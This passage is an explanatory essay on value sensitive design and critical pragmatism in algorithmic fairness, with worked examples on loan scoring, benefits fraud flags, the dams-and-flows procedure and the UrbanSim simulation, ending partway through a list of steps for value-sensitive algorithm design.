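# Value sensitive design and critical pragmatism: two ways of handling stakeholder values in algorithmic systems

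## Why algorithms raise questions about whose values count

Value sensitive design (VSD) and critical pragmatism are two approaches to deciding whose concerns a design or plan will serve when the people it is meant for disagree. Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed VSD since the 1990s as a method for technology designers. Critical pragmatism comes from urban planning, where the theorist John Forester developed it from planners' own accounts of public conflict. In *A Critical Pragmatism Approach for Algorithmic Fairness*, Gosciak, Levy and Koenecke (2026) proposed applying Forester's approach to algorithmic fairness, the field that studies whether computer systems treat people justly. They described it as a complement to VSD.

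Algorithmic systems score, rank, match or recommend. For example, they grade defendants by risk, assign pupils to schools, and sort loan applicants into approved and rejected. The term covers the computer procedure and the people and rules around it, because a score has no effect until someone decides what happens to people who fall below a cutoff.

### The choices inside a loan score

A bank that wants to score mortgage applicants must first choose a target, the outcome the score predicts. Creditworthiness can't be observed directly, so the bank's analysts pick a stand-in, such as whether past borrowers missed three payments in a row. Using a different stand-in, such as whether the bank ultimately lost money on the loan, would rank some of the same people differently. A borrower who fell behind during an illness and later caught up would count as a bad risk only under the first measure.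 *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020) draws on a 2016 analysis by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst to list the ways such choices can disadvantage a group. The sources of disadvantage include the target, the training data, the inputs and the proxies (data points that track group membership closely enough to stand in for it).

The inputs to a credit score matter to people like a tenant who has paid rent on time for ten years but never held a credit card. If the score counts only debts, that tenant has almost no record. Gosciak and colleagues note that adding rental payments to credit scoring can open credit to more borrowers. Leaving them out need not involve ill will, but it counts borrowing, and not paying rent, as evidence of reliability.

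The analysts must also set a threshold for approving loans. In an invented example, a repaid loan earns the bank $10,000 and a default costs it $40,000. If *p* is an applicant's probability of default, the bank expects to gain (1 − *p*) × 10,000 and to lose *p* × 40,000, so lending pays whenever *p* is below 20 per cent. This calculation leaves out harm to the applicant. If the analysts count the harm of refusing a family that would have repaid as $10,000, the threshold rises to about 33 per cent. If they then add $40,000 for the harm of a default to the borrower, who may lose a home and savings, the threshold returns to 20 per cent. All three calculations use the same data and formula, but they differ in whose losses count and how heavily, which past loan records cannot settle.

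People can agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether an algorithm is fair. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, overestimated the risk of black defendants and underestimated that of white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool was fair because it was about equally accurate for both groups. According to Simon and colleagues, the journalists did not accept equal accuracy as fairness while serious errors fell more often on one group. Both sides had real figures to support them, but when two groups reoffend at different recorded rates, an imperfect score generally cannot satisfy both standards, so somebody has to choose between them.

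### Values, stakeholders and ways of taking part

*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) defines a value as whatever matters to people in their lives, "with a focus on ethics and morality". The earlier definition, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2006), was looser and included anything a person or group considers important, from children and friendship to morning tea. The later wording puts privacy or fairness ahead of a preference for one screen colour over another, but it fits a bank's wish for a good return less well. That wish is important to the bank and will shape the score whether or not anyone lists it among the values.

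A stakeholder is anyone the system affects. Direct stakeholders interact with the system or its output, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it but rarely or never use it. In the 2006 chapter's example of computerised medical records, insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses are direct stakeholders. Patients are indirect stakeholders, and designers had often neglected them even though the records were about them. For a loan score, direct stakeholders include the officer who reads it and the applicant who types details into the bank's website. Indirect stakeholders include the applicant's children and the neighbours on a street where the bank seldom lends.

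Participation is any involvement such people have in a decision, including answering a survey. Deliberation is discussion in which people with opposed views answer one another and may change their positions. If a bank interviews two hundred tenants about rent records, the tenants have participated. They deliberate only if they hear and reply to the credit officers' worry, perhaps that landlords keep unreliable records, and the officers have to respond. Even thorough deliberation can leave the final decision with the bank. Gosciak and colleagues observe that most participatory projects in machine learning stop at interviews or group discussions, and that open, deliberative public meetings are relatively rare.

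### Where value sensitive design came from

In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) trace the method to a 1992 paper by Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn on human agency and responsible computer system design. That paper examined what kind of agency people and machines have and what follows for moral responsibility, and it ended with a call for evidence about how people actually reason morally. Friedman introduced the name in a short piece in 1996, and an edited volume followed in 1997. In 1999 Friedman and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where the three set up a research laboratory for the method. Workshops in 1999 and 2000, funded by the US National Science Foundation, brought in philosophers, security researchers and specialists in workplace computing.

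Value sensitive design drew on related fields. The 2006 chapter credits computer ethics with clarifying the values at stake in computing, and participatory design, which centred on the workplace, with building democratic values into design practice. Friedman and colleagues wanted to work beyond the workplace and to consider more values than participation and democracy. They also wanted to address values early, while a design could still change.

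Value sensitive design researchers took up unfair treatment by computers early on. In 1996 Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum classified bias in computer systems by its origin, and Simon and colleagues still find their categories useful for machine learning. Preexisting bias comes from society or from individual designers, as when a loan-scoring model is trained on decades of discriminatory lending. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools, including attempts to quantify something that is hard to quantify. Emergent bias appears only once a system is in use, when the population or its values no longer match the designers' assumptions. Even if a bank thoroughly cleaned its historical data, its loan scores could still have technical or emergent bias.

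### Where critical pragmatism came from

Critical pragmatism grew out of planners' reckoning with the failure of the rational-comprehensive model, the dominant doctrine in American planning in the middle of the twentieth century. Under this model, an expert planner sets a plan's objectives, draws up alternatives and evaluates each against those objectives. Gosciak and colleagues list the planners' tools as systems analysis, computational models and quantifiable metrics, all of which a data science team might use today.

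Urban renewal became the standard example of what went wrong. According to the economist Jessica LaVoice, the federal programme's stated objectives under the Housing Act of 1949 were to eliminate substandard housing and secure a decent home for every American family. The first chapter of the *New York State Climate Impacts Assessment* reports that Congress set aside $1 billion to help localities clear "slums and blighted areas", and that cities often acquired buildings through eminent domain, the power to take private property for public purposes. Cities then razed the buildings and used the land for highways, offices and middle-class housing.

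*Renewing Inequality* (Nelson, Cebul and colleagues, 2017), an interactive atlas of the programme, documents more than 300,000 families whom cities displaced between 1955 and 1966. It also records that the ostensible goal was better housing, but that over time cities spent the money on commercial and industrial redevelopment. At the peak in the mid-1960s, cities displaced at least 50,000 families a year, according to an essay at History News Network. The burden fell unevenly. In Baltimore, families of colour made up 74 per cent of the more than 8,600 families the city displaced (University of Richmond, 2017).

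The writer Jane Jacobs became the best-known opponent of this kind of planning. She saw the city as an "immense laboratory of trial and error" and accused planners of imposing abstract visions on places they did not understand. One of her examples was Morningside Heights in New York, which declined after slum clearance and a new middle-income housing project that were expected to improve it.

Expert ignorance does not fully explain what went wrong in urban renewal. *Systemic racism*, a review article, describes a rule that required planners to identify a replacement home for every one they tore down. Where the displaced families were Black, building the replacements in a white district was politically impossible. So officials cleared a second Black neighbourhood and built high-rise projects to house the people of both, which produced neighbourhood poverty rates of 90 per cent or more. Better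 knowledge of what the residents valued would not have removed that political obstacle. Planners did fail to find out what people cared about, and interviews and surveys might have helped with that, but residents also lacked the power to stop the plan, whatever anyone knew about their wishes. Much of the difference between VSD and critical pragmatism lies in how much weight each gives to that lack of power.

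### Wicked problems

The planners' own critics included Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, two Berkeley professors, one in architecture and the other in city planning. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), they argued that social policy deals with "wicked" problems, unlike the "tame" ones common in science and engineering. A wicked problem has no agreed formulation, no stopping point and no purely technical test of success. They wrote that in a society of many groups "there is no objective definition of equity" for experts to apply. Gosciak and colleagues apply all ten of Rittel and Webber's criteria to a mortgage lending algorithm, but four are enough to show that it poses a wicked problem.

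Wicked problems have no definitive formulation. For example, some people consider a lending algorithm fair if it makes the same prediction for two applicants who differ only in race. Others think fairness requires a correction for race, because past discrimination shaped the incomes and savings that the algorithm uses. These are different problems, and solving one does not solve the other.

The engineers also have no rule for when to stop. Even if they clean the data until the predictions are accurate and unbiased, gaps in home ownership between racial groups will probably remain, and the lender could go on to adjust its risk thresholds or help with down payments. The team stops when it runs out of money or patience, or when it judges the result good enough.

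Solutions can be judged good or bad, but not true or false like the solution to an equation. Engineers may be satisfied with a technical correction while policymakers want a change in who owns homes, and neither group can prove the other wrong.

Finally, every attempt counts, because people live with the consequences. A family refused a mortgage in 2015 because of a faulty score cannot get back the years in which it might have built up wealth in a house. This criterion fits software less well than it fits urban demolition, because a bank can test a revised score on last year's applications before using it on anyone, and a city cannot test a demolition that way. The bank's test is incomplete, though, because it has no repayment records for the people it refused.

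Parts of the lending problem are tame. There is a right answer to whether the code computes the score its designers intended, and to whether about 10 per cent of borrowers default when their predicted risk is 10 per cent. The wicked parts are deciding what the score is for and who bears its errors.

### Pragmatism in outline

If no formula settles such questions, planners needed another account of how to get better at them, and many turned to pragmatism. Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and John Dewey, the philosophers of this tradition, distrusted principles fixed in advance of experience. Dewey (1859–1952) extended the idea to morals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he separated valuing something, which is liking it and tending to go after it, from evaluating it, which is asking whether one ought to. In the entry's example, a person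 who loves ice cream discovers that it brings on a stomach ache, and compares giving it up, taking pills and buying a lactose-free kind by imagining how each would turn out. The conclusion is a prediction about what will prove satisfactory, which the person tests by acting on it, and even a well-confirmed value judgment stays provisional.

For the loan score, this means treating "it is fairer to count rent" as something to try rather than a principle to defend. The bank counts rent for a time and looks at who gets loans, who defaults and how the people concerned regard the result. The ice-cream case is easy because the person who makes the judgment also has the stomach ache. With a loan score, the bank runs the trial and the applicants live with much of the outcome, so it matters a great deal who decides whether the result is satisfactory. Dewey's standard was the widest consequences for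 everyone, and his view of democracy was consistent with this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy* reports that he cared about how the majority came to be formed, as well as the vote itself. Planning theorists who took up this view concentrated on public discussion.

Dewey's pragmatism conflicts somewhat with the theory of wicked problems. Rittel and Webber warned that planners get no opportunity to learn by trial and error, but a pragmatist recommends something very like it. One can reconcile the two by keeping trials small and reversible and by working through the likely consequences beforehand with the people who would bear them. This is harder to do for a national lending rule, for example, than for a single branch's policy.

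### The questions for comparison

Gosciak and colleagues call the two approaches complementary and add that a critical pragmatist would consider how power and resources shape participation, but they say little else about how the approaches fit together. This leaves several points open to disagreement. A designer who has collected stakeholders' values still needs a reason to prioritise one over another, and that reason might come from moral theory, the number of people who hold the value or how well it stands up to public argument. It is also unclear how much weight to give interviews or surveys when respondents depend on the organisation conducting them. Public deliberation may correct for that dependence, or it may favour people with the time and confidence to speak at meetings. Whatever stakeholders say, the bank, agency or school district that controls the system may have no obligation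 to change it.

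## What value sensitive design tells designers to do

Value sensitive design gives designers a set of methods to choose from and a few commitments to keep whichever they choose. Friedman and colleagues described 14 methods in their 2017 survey, and Friedman and Hendry listed 17 by 2019. Researchers borrowed some from the social sciences, such as the semi-structured interview, and invented others when a project got stuck. The methods have no fixed order, but nearly every project has to work out whom the technology affects, what those people care about, and what to do when their concerns conflict.

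Suppose a benefits office wants software that flags claims for possible fraud. Its managers want to lose less money, its caseworkers want fewer pointless reviews, and claimants want their payments to arrive on time.

Friedman and Hendry start from what they call an interactional stance, in which people shape technologies and technologies then shape what people do. A design can make a value easier or harder to realise but can't guarantee it. If the fraud software shows the reasons for each flag, a caseworker can question them, though one with 90 files to clear by Friday may accept every flag anyway. Designers should therefore expect unintended effects, and they may conclude that they should build nothing. For example, Friedman and Hendry say a design team might recommend going back to the old paper-based voting system if electronic voting machines lack a reliable chain of custody.

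### Three kinds of investigation

Designers carry out conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, and go back to each one as the others turn up something new.

In a conceptual investigation, designers work out who the stakeholders are, which values are at stake and what the words for those values mean. The definitions affect what designers need to check. A 1999 report on computer security used "trust" for systems that perform as expected. In 2000, Friedman and two colleagues defined it as a relationship between people, in which I trust you when you could harm me and I believe you won't. The benefits office would test its software for errors and security holes under the 1999 definition, but under the 2000 definition it would also have to find out whether claimants believe the office will treat them decently when it has the power to stop their income.

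In empirical investigations, designers study the people and organisations around the technology. They can use interviews, surveys, observation or experiments, and they look for gaps between what people say they do and what they actually do. They also examine incentives, such as whether the office rewards caseworkers for the number of claims they stop.

Technical investigations study the technology itself. Some examine which values the features of existing systems help or hinder. For example, a video link between offices can show colleagues clearly or as a blur, and this choice determines how much privacy each person gives up so that the others can know who is in. Other investigations produce new designs.

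A project on web browsers that began in 1999 combined all three. Websites were using cookies, small files stored in the browser, to track people, mostly without their knowledge. Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues first defined informed consent. They took "informed" to require disclosure and comprehension, and "consent" to require voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then checked browsers from 1995 to 1999 against these criteria and found that the browsers fell short, despite the industry's efforts. Next they built an add-on for the Mozilla browser that let people manage cookies as sites tried to set them. They evaluated the add-on and used the results to refine their definition.

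The definition was specific enough for the team to see where the browsers failed to meet it and what to build instead. They could not have worked this out from a general promise to respect users.

Friedman and Hendry reject some critics' view that the method requires a conceptual investigation first. They point to projects that began with fieldwork or with the technology.

### Finding the stakeholders

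Direct and indirect stakeholders are roles, so one person can be both. Friedman and colleagues give the example of an urban planner who uses a computer simulation to compare transport plans and also lives in the region where the roads will go. At the benefits office, a caseworker who uses the software might also have a brother whose claim it flags.

Friedman and Hendry name some indirect roles that designers often overlook. One is the bystander, who is near someone else's use of a technology. Another is the "human data point", a person whose details are in a system they cannot see. Past claimants would be human data points if the office trained its software on their old files. Designers should also consider people who use the system in ways nobody intended, including a trusted insider who steals.

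The list of groups a technology affects indirectly could go on indefinitely. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to list as many of these groups as they can, then prioritize those the technology affects strongly, especially where a moral issue is involved, and large groups that it affects somewhat. For the fraud software, the first list might include claimants' children, landlords who lose rent when a payment stops, charities that run food banks, taxpayers, and people who are entitled to benefits but too afraid of being accused to apply. Children would rank high because a wrongly stopped payment could leave them without meals, and taxpayers would qualify because there are so many of them.

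Designers must then give a reason for including each group and should explain why they left others out. Friedman and colleagues call this legitimating the stakeholders. It is one of the more useful requirements in the method, because a food bank left off the list can more easily dispute its exclusion when the reason is written down.

To help with the list, Daisy Yoo developed a set of wooden peg dolls called stakeholder tokens. Participants label a doll for each group, including those usually left out, and arrange the dolls on a large sheet of paper. They might turn two dolls away from each other to show a conflict.

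A study of large displays in windowless offices provides good evidence for looking beyond users. The displays showed live video of a public plaza outside, and the office workers seemed to gain some physiological benefit from the view. But the camera also filmed everyone who crossed the plaza, which raised concerns about privacy and security, particularly for women. A study of the office workers alone would have found the benefit and missed these concerns.

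Value sensitive design is less helpful when two groups' interests conflict. Friedman and Hendry say it offers no principled framework for deciding whom to include or when an indirect stakeholder's interest should outweigh a direct stakeholder's.

### Separating three sources of values

Designers also need to know where each value comes from, so they list project values, designer values and stakeholder values separately. Friedman and colleagues call this value source analysis. Project values are the project's stated commitments, and the team can later evaluate the system against them. They may come from a public process or from sponsors and clients. Designer values are the personal and professional convictions of the people who build the system.

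During the development of UrbanSim, a large simulation of land use and transport, the designers' own values differed from the project's. The designers leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project was committed to representing different points of view fairly, which meant treating economic development even-handedly too. Alan Borning and colleagues therefore scheduled regular design reviews to check that the team's preferences weren't taking over, and drew up principles for deciding what to work on first.

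The same discipline would apply to a programmer at the benefits office who considers the eligibility rules cruel. The programmer may well be right, but quietly tuning the software to miss certain kinds of overpayment would replace a public decision with a private conviction. If the office has publicly adopted the value that no household should wrongly lose its income, the programmer can appeal to it openly, as can claimants and junior staff. Friedman and colleagues suggest that project values can help justify considering less powerful stakeholders.

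Design teams can also publish a description of themselves. Researchers who worked with video interviews from the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda described the professional backgrounds of their American, Canadian and Rwandan members and stated that the work was independent of the Rwandan government, the tribunal and the United Nations. Readers could then judge what the team was likely to notice or miss.

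### From harms and benefits to values

After identifying the stakeholder groups, designers list the benefits and harms that each could experience and match them to values. Some matches are obvious, such as matching an invasion of privacy to the value of privacy. Others take more thought. In an example from Friedman and colleagues, a robot that keeps someone company raises questions about psychological welfare, but also about accountability, identity and whether the robot has any moral standing.

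A wrongly suspended payment would harm the claimant's welfare. It would also raise a question of accountability, because someone should have to answer for the mistake. If the software's errors fell mainly on people with irregular working hours, freedom from bias would be at stake too. A team that wrote down only "financial loss" might only repay the money, leaving the claimant without an explanation and the next claimant exposed to the same error.

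Friedman and colleagues published a table of 13 values that often matter in system design, including privacy, autonomy, trust, courtesy and calmness. The table saves time and gives a designer something to show a sceptical manager. They warn that any such list is incomplete and that people can misuse it to favour the listed values over others that matter as much. There is also a dispute over whether any values are universal. Friedman and colleagues recommend asking stakeholders as well as using the table.

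The team then writes a working definition of each important value, drawing on philosophy where that helps. Each definition is only a few sentences long, so that the team can use it in a design meeting.

### Asking people what matters to them

Friedman and colleagues recommend that interviewers ask whether it is all right or not all right for a technology to do something, and then ask "Why?" In one illustration, an older person objects to home video monitoring. Asked why, the person says the family may know that visitors come, but not who they are. Asked why again, the person explains that there might be a new friend and that this is nobody else's business. The two follow-up questions show that the person wants the family to feel reassured but also wants some privacy, whereas a satisfaction survey would have recorded a dislike of cameras. A system that reported only the presence of a visitor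 could provide both reassurance and privacy.

Interviewers often learn more by asking about a concrete case than by asking a direct question like "What is privacy?", because people have many ideas they can't readily put into words. Interviewers can also vary the case by degrees. In one study of online public records, researchers asked people how comfortable they would be with searches by state, then by city, by neighbourhood, by home address, and finally by a person's full name. The answers can show where an acceptable practice becomes objectionable.

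Value scenarios are short stories about a technology in use, written to show how it affects bystanders and what happens once many people have it. In 2010, Czeskis and colleagues wrote roughly 20 of them before interviewing anyone about phone software for parents of teenagers. In one, a widowed father secretly installs a tracking application on his son's phone after a colleague says that parents who don't use one are negligent. He finds nothing to worry about, learns a great deal about his son's best friend, and loses his son's trust when the boy catches him. The story lets designers ask how parents' idea of good parenting might change once most of them can spy, a question that a list of features would not raise.

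Stakeholders can write the stories too. In 2011 Woelfer and colleagues asked homeless young people, and the service providers and police officers who dealt with them, how mobile phones might keep homeless young people safe. One young man would have used a phone to record harassment by the police. Another doubted that phones made anyone safer, since a person who reported a crime "might get beat up later for snitching". A designer who equated safety with quick access to the police would have misunderstood both of them.

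The same young people marked safe and unsafe places on a map of the neighbourhood. Sketches like these can reveal ideas that people struggle to put into words. In a study of web browsers, one participant drew a secure connection as scrambled information in transit, and another drew it as a box around a place on the web. People with such different ideas of a secure connection may take different risks with a credit card number.

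Designers can also show people rough models of things that don't exist yet. Denning and colleagues gave patients with implanted heart devices mock-ups of ways to control access to the devices, including a bracelet engraved with a password and a tattoo encoding one. A set of 32 prompts called Envisioning Cards serves a similar purpose in workshops. According to *About VSD*, the research group's own summary, people have used the cards in East Africa to help design national health care systems.

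### Weighing values with dams and flows

After these steps, the design team will usually be left with values that conflict. Friedman and Hendry prefer to call these conflicts tensions, because a designer who expects a trade-off will look only for designs that sacrifice one value to another. They suggest looking for an action that people can support for different reasons. For example, two household members can agree on a timer that runs the dishwasher at night, one to save money and the other to save energy. If nothing works, Friedman and Hendry recommend pausing in case better ideas turn up or circumstances change.

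The most definite procedure for choosing between options is value dams and flows. Designers first remove any option that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly oppose; these objections are the dams. They then favour the remaining options that a good percentage of people find appealing, which are the flows.

Let *n* be the number of people surveyed, *s* the number who strongly oppose an option and *f* the number who like it. The team picks a dam threshold *d* and a flow threshold *w*. It removes the option if *s*/*n* is at least *d*. Otherwise, it favours the option if *f*/*n* is at least *w*. Researchers have set *d* at around 7 to 10 per cent, but Friedman and colleagues call the right threshold an open research question, and they give no figure for *w*.

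Suppose the benefits office surveys 200 people about three ways to use its fraud software. The office sets the dam threshold at 8 per cent, or 16 people, and the flow threshold at half, or 100 people.

| Option | In favour | Strongly opposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: suspend flagged payments automatically | 120 (60%) | 24 (12%) | Removed |
| B: send the flag to a caseworker, with reasons | 110 (55%) | 8 (4%) | Favoured |
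| C: check claims at random | 50 (25%) | 6 (3%) | Kept, but not favoured |

If the office chose the option with the most supporters, it would choose automatic suspension. Using dams and flows, it would instead choose the caseworker option, which has ten fewer supporters but also 16 fewer strong opponents. The office could still use random checks, perhaps as an addition to option B.

The case for giving a minority so much weight is that strong objections often point to serious harm. Someone who likes automatic suspension may expect a slightly more efficient office, while someone who strongly opposes it may fear a month without rent money. A count of supporters would treat these two views as equal. For the procedure to work, the survey has to separate strong opposition from mild dislike.

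The office would remove automatic suspension at any threshold from 7 to 10 per cent, so the undecided threshold doesn't affect this option. It would affect an option with 17 strong opponents (8.5 per cent), which the office would remove at a threshold of 8 per cent and keep at 10. The office ought to set the threshold before it sees the answers.

A bigger difficulty is that the calculation counts objections regardless of the reasons for them. If 20 managers among the 200 strongly opposed giving reasons for flags because they disliked being second-guessed, option B would be ruled out too. Conversely, a group with fewer than 16 members in the sample could never rule out an option on its own. The interviews can show which objections rest on a serious harm, so designers have good reason to consider them alongside the count. The office should also include its existing fraud checks in the list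 of options. Otherwise, if people object to every new option, the existing checks will stay in place by default, even if people object to them more.

Other teams have used the procedure mainly to rule out design options. Denning and colleagues used it to discard security measures that heart patients found objectionable. Czeskis and colleagues used it to identify when software should not collect data about teenagers for their parents.

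### The groupware study

Jessica Miller, Friedman and two colleagues ran an early test of the procedure at a large software company and published the study in 2007. They worked on CodeCOOP, a groupware system (software for shared work) in which programmers could store reusable code and answer one another's questions.

Systems of this kind often fail because a few people do the work of contributing while many others benefit, a problem the researcher Jonathan Grudin described in 1988. Reputation and privacy added to the difficulty. Programmers who post clumsy code or ask basic questions may look incompetent.

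Miller and colleagues listed possible technical features, such as anonymous posts and public statistics on how often people used a contribution. They also listed possible management policies, such as counting contributions in annual performance reviews. They then surveyed stakeholders about both lists and used dams and flows to decide what to keep. Since contributors bore most of the burden, the team chose a design and policies that favoured them.

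Friedman and Hendry report that the unit that had commissioned the system adopted it, and that management then released it across an organisation of more than 30,000 software engineers. That figure is the number of engineers in the organisation, not the number who answered the survey or used the system. Adoption is a reasonable measure of success for a kind of software that people often ignore. But we can't tell from adoption how much of the success came from dams and flows, because the features and the policies changed together and there was no second unit for comparison. The company controlled both the software and the performance reviews, so it could act on whatever the survey found.

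### Changing policy along with the technology

The CodeCOOP team could not have solved its problem with software alone. Anonymous posting protects a nervous programmer but makes it harder for a manager to give credit, so the feature and the review policy had to fit together. Friedman and Hendry call this the co-evolution of technology and social structure. They even treat policy as a form of technology, which lets designers propose changes to policy as well as to software.

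Another team did this with a software licence. It had built an open-source system for phones that used a person's location. Because anyone could copy and alter the code, a later developer could have removed the privacy protections. The team worked out which protections mattered, and lawyers wrote them into the licence so that people who adapted the code had to keep them.

The benefits office would need something similar for option B. Sending a flag to a caseworker doesn't protect claimants if the office's rules let payments stop while the file waits. The office would have to change the rules so that payments continue until a caseworker decides, and give caseworkers enough time to read the reasons. These changes require no code, and they may matter more to claimants than the software's accuracy.

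### From a value to a requirement

Engineers have to translate a value such as accountability into specific requirements before they can build for it. In *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel does this with a values hierarchy, which has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm states what should be achieved or respected for the sake of the value, and a requirement states what the design must do for the sake of the norm. In his example of housing for laying hens, the value is animal welfare, one norm is that hens should have enough living space, and the corresponding requirement is a minimum area per bird.

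For the fraud software, the value of accountability might lead to the norm that claimants can learn why the software flagged them and can challenge the flag. From that norm the office could derive three requirements:

- Each notice gives the main reasons for the flag in plain language.
- The system blocks any suspension until a named caseworker has recorded a decision.
- The office answers a challenge within ten working days.

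An engineer can test each of these requirements. A claimant who wonders why a caseworker's name appears on the letter can trace that requirement back up to the value of accountability.

The hierarchy also helps people find out what they disagree about. A manager who wants 15 days instead of 10 disputes a requirement, while a fraud investigator who thinks claimants shouldn't see the reasons, because cheats would learn how to avoid detection, disputes the norm. These disagreements need separate discussions, and in a meeting about "transparency" the two people might easily talk past each other.

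But each step down is a judgement that other people could make differently. A design can also meet the requirement and fail the norm. If the notice gives "irregular income pattern" as the reason, it may meet the requirement but tell the claimant nothing. To check, the office would have to show claimants draft notices and ask what they understood, which takes the team back to an empirical investigation.

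### "Progress, not perfection"

All of this could paralyse a small team with a deadline. Friedman and colleagues answer with the motto "progress, not perfection". Philosophers have argued about values for thousands of years without agreeing, and designers can't wait for them. Friedman and Hendry therefore let each project choose its ethical theory, and ask designers to commit to values as engineers already commit to reliability and efficiency. Engineers don't promise that a system will never fail, but people can still call a system poor or its designer negligent, and Friedman and Hendry want the same to hold for values.

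The comparison with reliability is good up to a point, because engineers can count failures per thousand hours but have no such unit for progress on fairness or dignity. A team could use the motto to excuse almost any result unless it has stated its project values in advance and checks the finished system against them. The method's developers know that this problem is unsolved. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) listed eight "grand challenges" for value sensitive design, including evaluating the method, prioritising values and dealing with value tensions.

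### Current practice

Value sensitive design remains in use. *Human Connection as the Design Goal* (Verwijs, 2026), from Delft University of Technology, applies it to reputation and recognition on collaborative platforms, a problem much like the one at the software company two decades earlier.

*Guide for co-creation of ethical software* (Dullaert and Lämmerhirt, 2026), from the Amsterdam research organisation Waag Futurelab, describes the practice more fully. It gives instructions for project managers, developers and researchers, based on Mobifree, an EU-funded project on mobile software. The guide divides the work into six steps: setting the scope, identifying stakeholders, understanding their values, analysing those values, handling value tensions and designing interventions.

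Value sensitive design tells designers to separate values from preferences. A preference is the option someone likes better, and a value is the reason they care. For example, claimants at a benefits office might prefer text messages to letters. If they prefer texts because other people in a shared house open their post, the value is privacy, and a text that others can read on a locked phone could be just as bad.

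The guide fits these steps into the short, repeated cycles that most companies now use to write software. Developers plan and build a batch of work, then identify stakeholders, make prototypes and test the prototypes with questions about values. From the tests, the team defines values and identifies tensions between them, then turns both into requirements for the next batch. The team can therefore correct a misreading of someone's values within the next cycle or two, but it may also be tempted to put off the awkward tensions each time.

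In the Mobifree project, civil servants, app developers, humanitarian aid providers and young adults tried out an operating system, app stores and chat applications that were alternatives to the large technology companies' products. The developers of this software were partners in the project, so the findings went straight to people who could act on them.

One of the project's aims was to cut ties with Google and other large providers as far as possible. In value sensitive design, this is a project value, and it could conflict with the wishes of a civil servant who only needs a working office calendar. Dullaert and Lämmerhirt also warn that software can create unintended risks for an organisation's beneficiaries and clients. People who receive humanitarian aid would be indirect stakeholders of an aid worker's chat application, but they were not one of the four groups.

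## Value sensitive design applied to algorithms

Alan Borning, Batya Friedman and their colleagues applied value sensitive design to UrbanSim, a large computational model that simulates how a metropolitan area grows over 20 years or more. Planners enter a scenario, such as a new rail line combined with a limit on building at the city's edge. The program simulates how households, businesses and property developers respond, and projects where people will live and work, how they will travel and what resources they will use. By 2004 planners had used it around Honolulu, Salt Lake City, Houston, and Eugene and Springfield in Oregon.

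The team had promised to be even-handed despite its own environmental leanings. Borning, Friedman and Kahn explained in *Designing for Human Values in an Urban Simulation System* (2004) that the software would openly support only fairness, accountability and democracy. Anything else people in a region might care about, from property rights to open space, counted as a stakeholder value, which the model was not to favour or exclude in advance.

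Keeping that promise took extra programming. Some residents cared about walkable neighbourhoods, but a model of walking needs a finer map than a model of car traffic. If the team had left walking out for convenience, the software would have been biased against it. To be accountable, the team also published the code. Friedman and colleagues describe a real traffic light in the laboratory that turned red whenever a new version failed a test, with a copy on the project's website.

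To check the forecasts, the team gave the model 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield, ran it to 1994 and compared the projected jobs in each 150-metre square with the actual ones. The correlation was 0.917 over a one-square radius, where 1 would be a perfect match. A forecast of no change might also have scored well, because places with many jobs in 1980 probably still had many in 1994.

### Indicators for public debate

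UrbanSim shows residents and officials its results as indicators, each of which measures a single feature of a scenario, such as the acres of rural land converted to urban use each year. A resident who cares about farmland can use that indicator to compare two transport plans, while a builder can look at how much land each plan leaves for housing.

However, the choice of indicators is already part of the argument. In *Informing public deliberation*, Borning, Friedman and colleagues (2005) wanted to treat all sides fairly and still give them room to advocate. They drew on philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communicative action, which concerns discussion in which people try to understand rather than manipulate one another.

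Their solution was to separate description from advocacy, much as a newspaper separates its news from its editorials. Technical pages define each indicator and give the code that computes it. On other pages, organisations explain which indicators matter most to them and what a good result would be. For *Laying the Foundations for Public Participation and Value Advocacy*, Friedman, Borning and colleagues (2008) recruited an environmental group, a county government programme and the state's association of realtors to write such pages. The environmental group directed readers to population density, as a measure of sprawl. The realtors directed them to the acres of vacant land available to builders, because they believed a shortage of land for housing harms a community. The researchers wrote the first draft of every page, but the organisations didn't have to agree with one another.

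The organisations could also ask for new indicators. UrbanSim then had 41, including 23 on land use and real estate and none on environmental impact. The team attributed this gap to technical obstacles, especially the difficulty of connecting UrbanSim to a separate travel model. The team's regular design reviews guarded against giving the environment too much weight, so they would not have caught the gap. After the requests, the team added 13 indicators, including greenhouse gas emissions and the share of trips by public transport. It decided against setting priorities by majority vote alone, because some issues, such as wheelchair access, affect few people but matter morally.

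The researchers then interviewed 20 Seattle residents for 90 minutes each. Everyone who gave an opinion agreed that the whole system was useful for supporting diverse views, and 89 per cent thought it useful for the democratic process. But only 11 of the 20 thought it would be acceptable as the sole source of information about the indicators. Far fewer would have accepted only the technical pages (20 per cent) or only one organisation's page (15 to 30 per cent), so people seemed to find the combination fairer than its parts. One resident remembered a man who brought his own transport model to public meetings, where nobody else had the expertise to use it.

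Half of the interviewees had done postgraduate study, so their answers are a poor guide to how people less used to reading charts would respond to the system. The team also had not tried the indicators on a major public decision. Borning and colleagues acknowledged in 2004 that the software could not fix a badly flawed political process.

### A recruitment algorithm for Wikipedia

UrbanSim gives people material for an argument, and they then make the decision. An algorithm that recommends job candidates has to include some judgement about who is suitable. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, adapted value sensitive design to algorithms of this kind. Their method has five steps:

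1. Identify the stakeholders and learn what they want and value.
2. Choose algorithms that fit those values and build prototypes.
3. Agree with the community on how to test the prototypes and recruit participants.
4. Release the prototypes, collect feedback and revise them.
5. Evaluate whether people accept the algorithm, whether it is accurate and what effect it has on the community.

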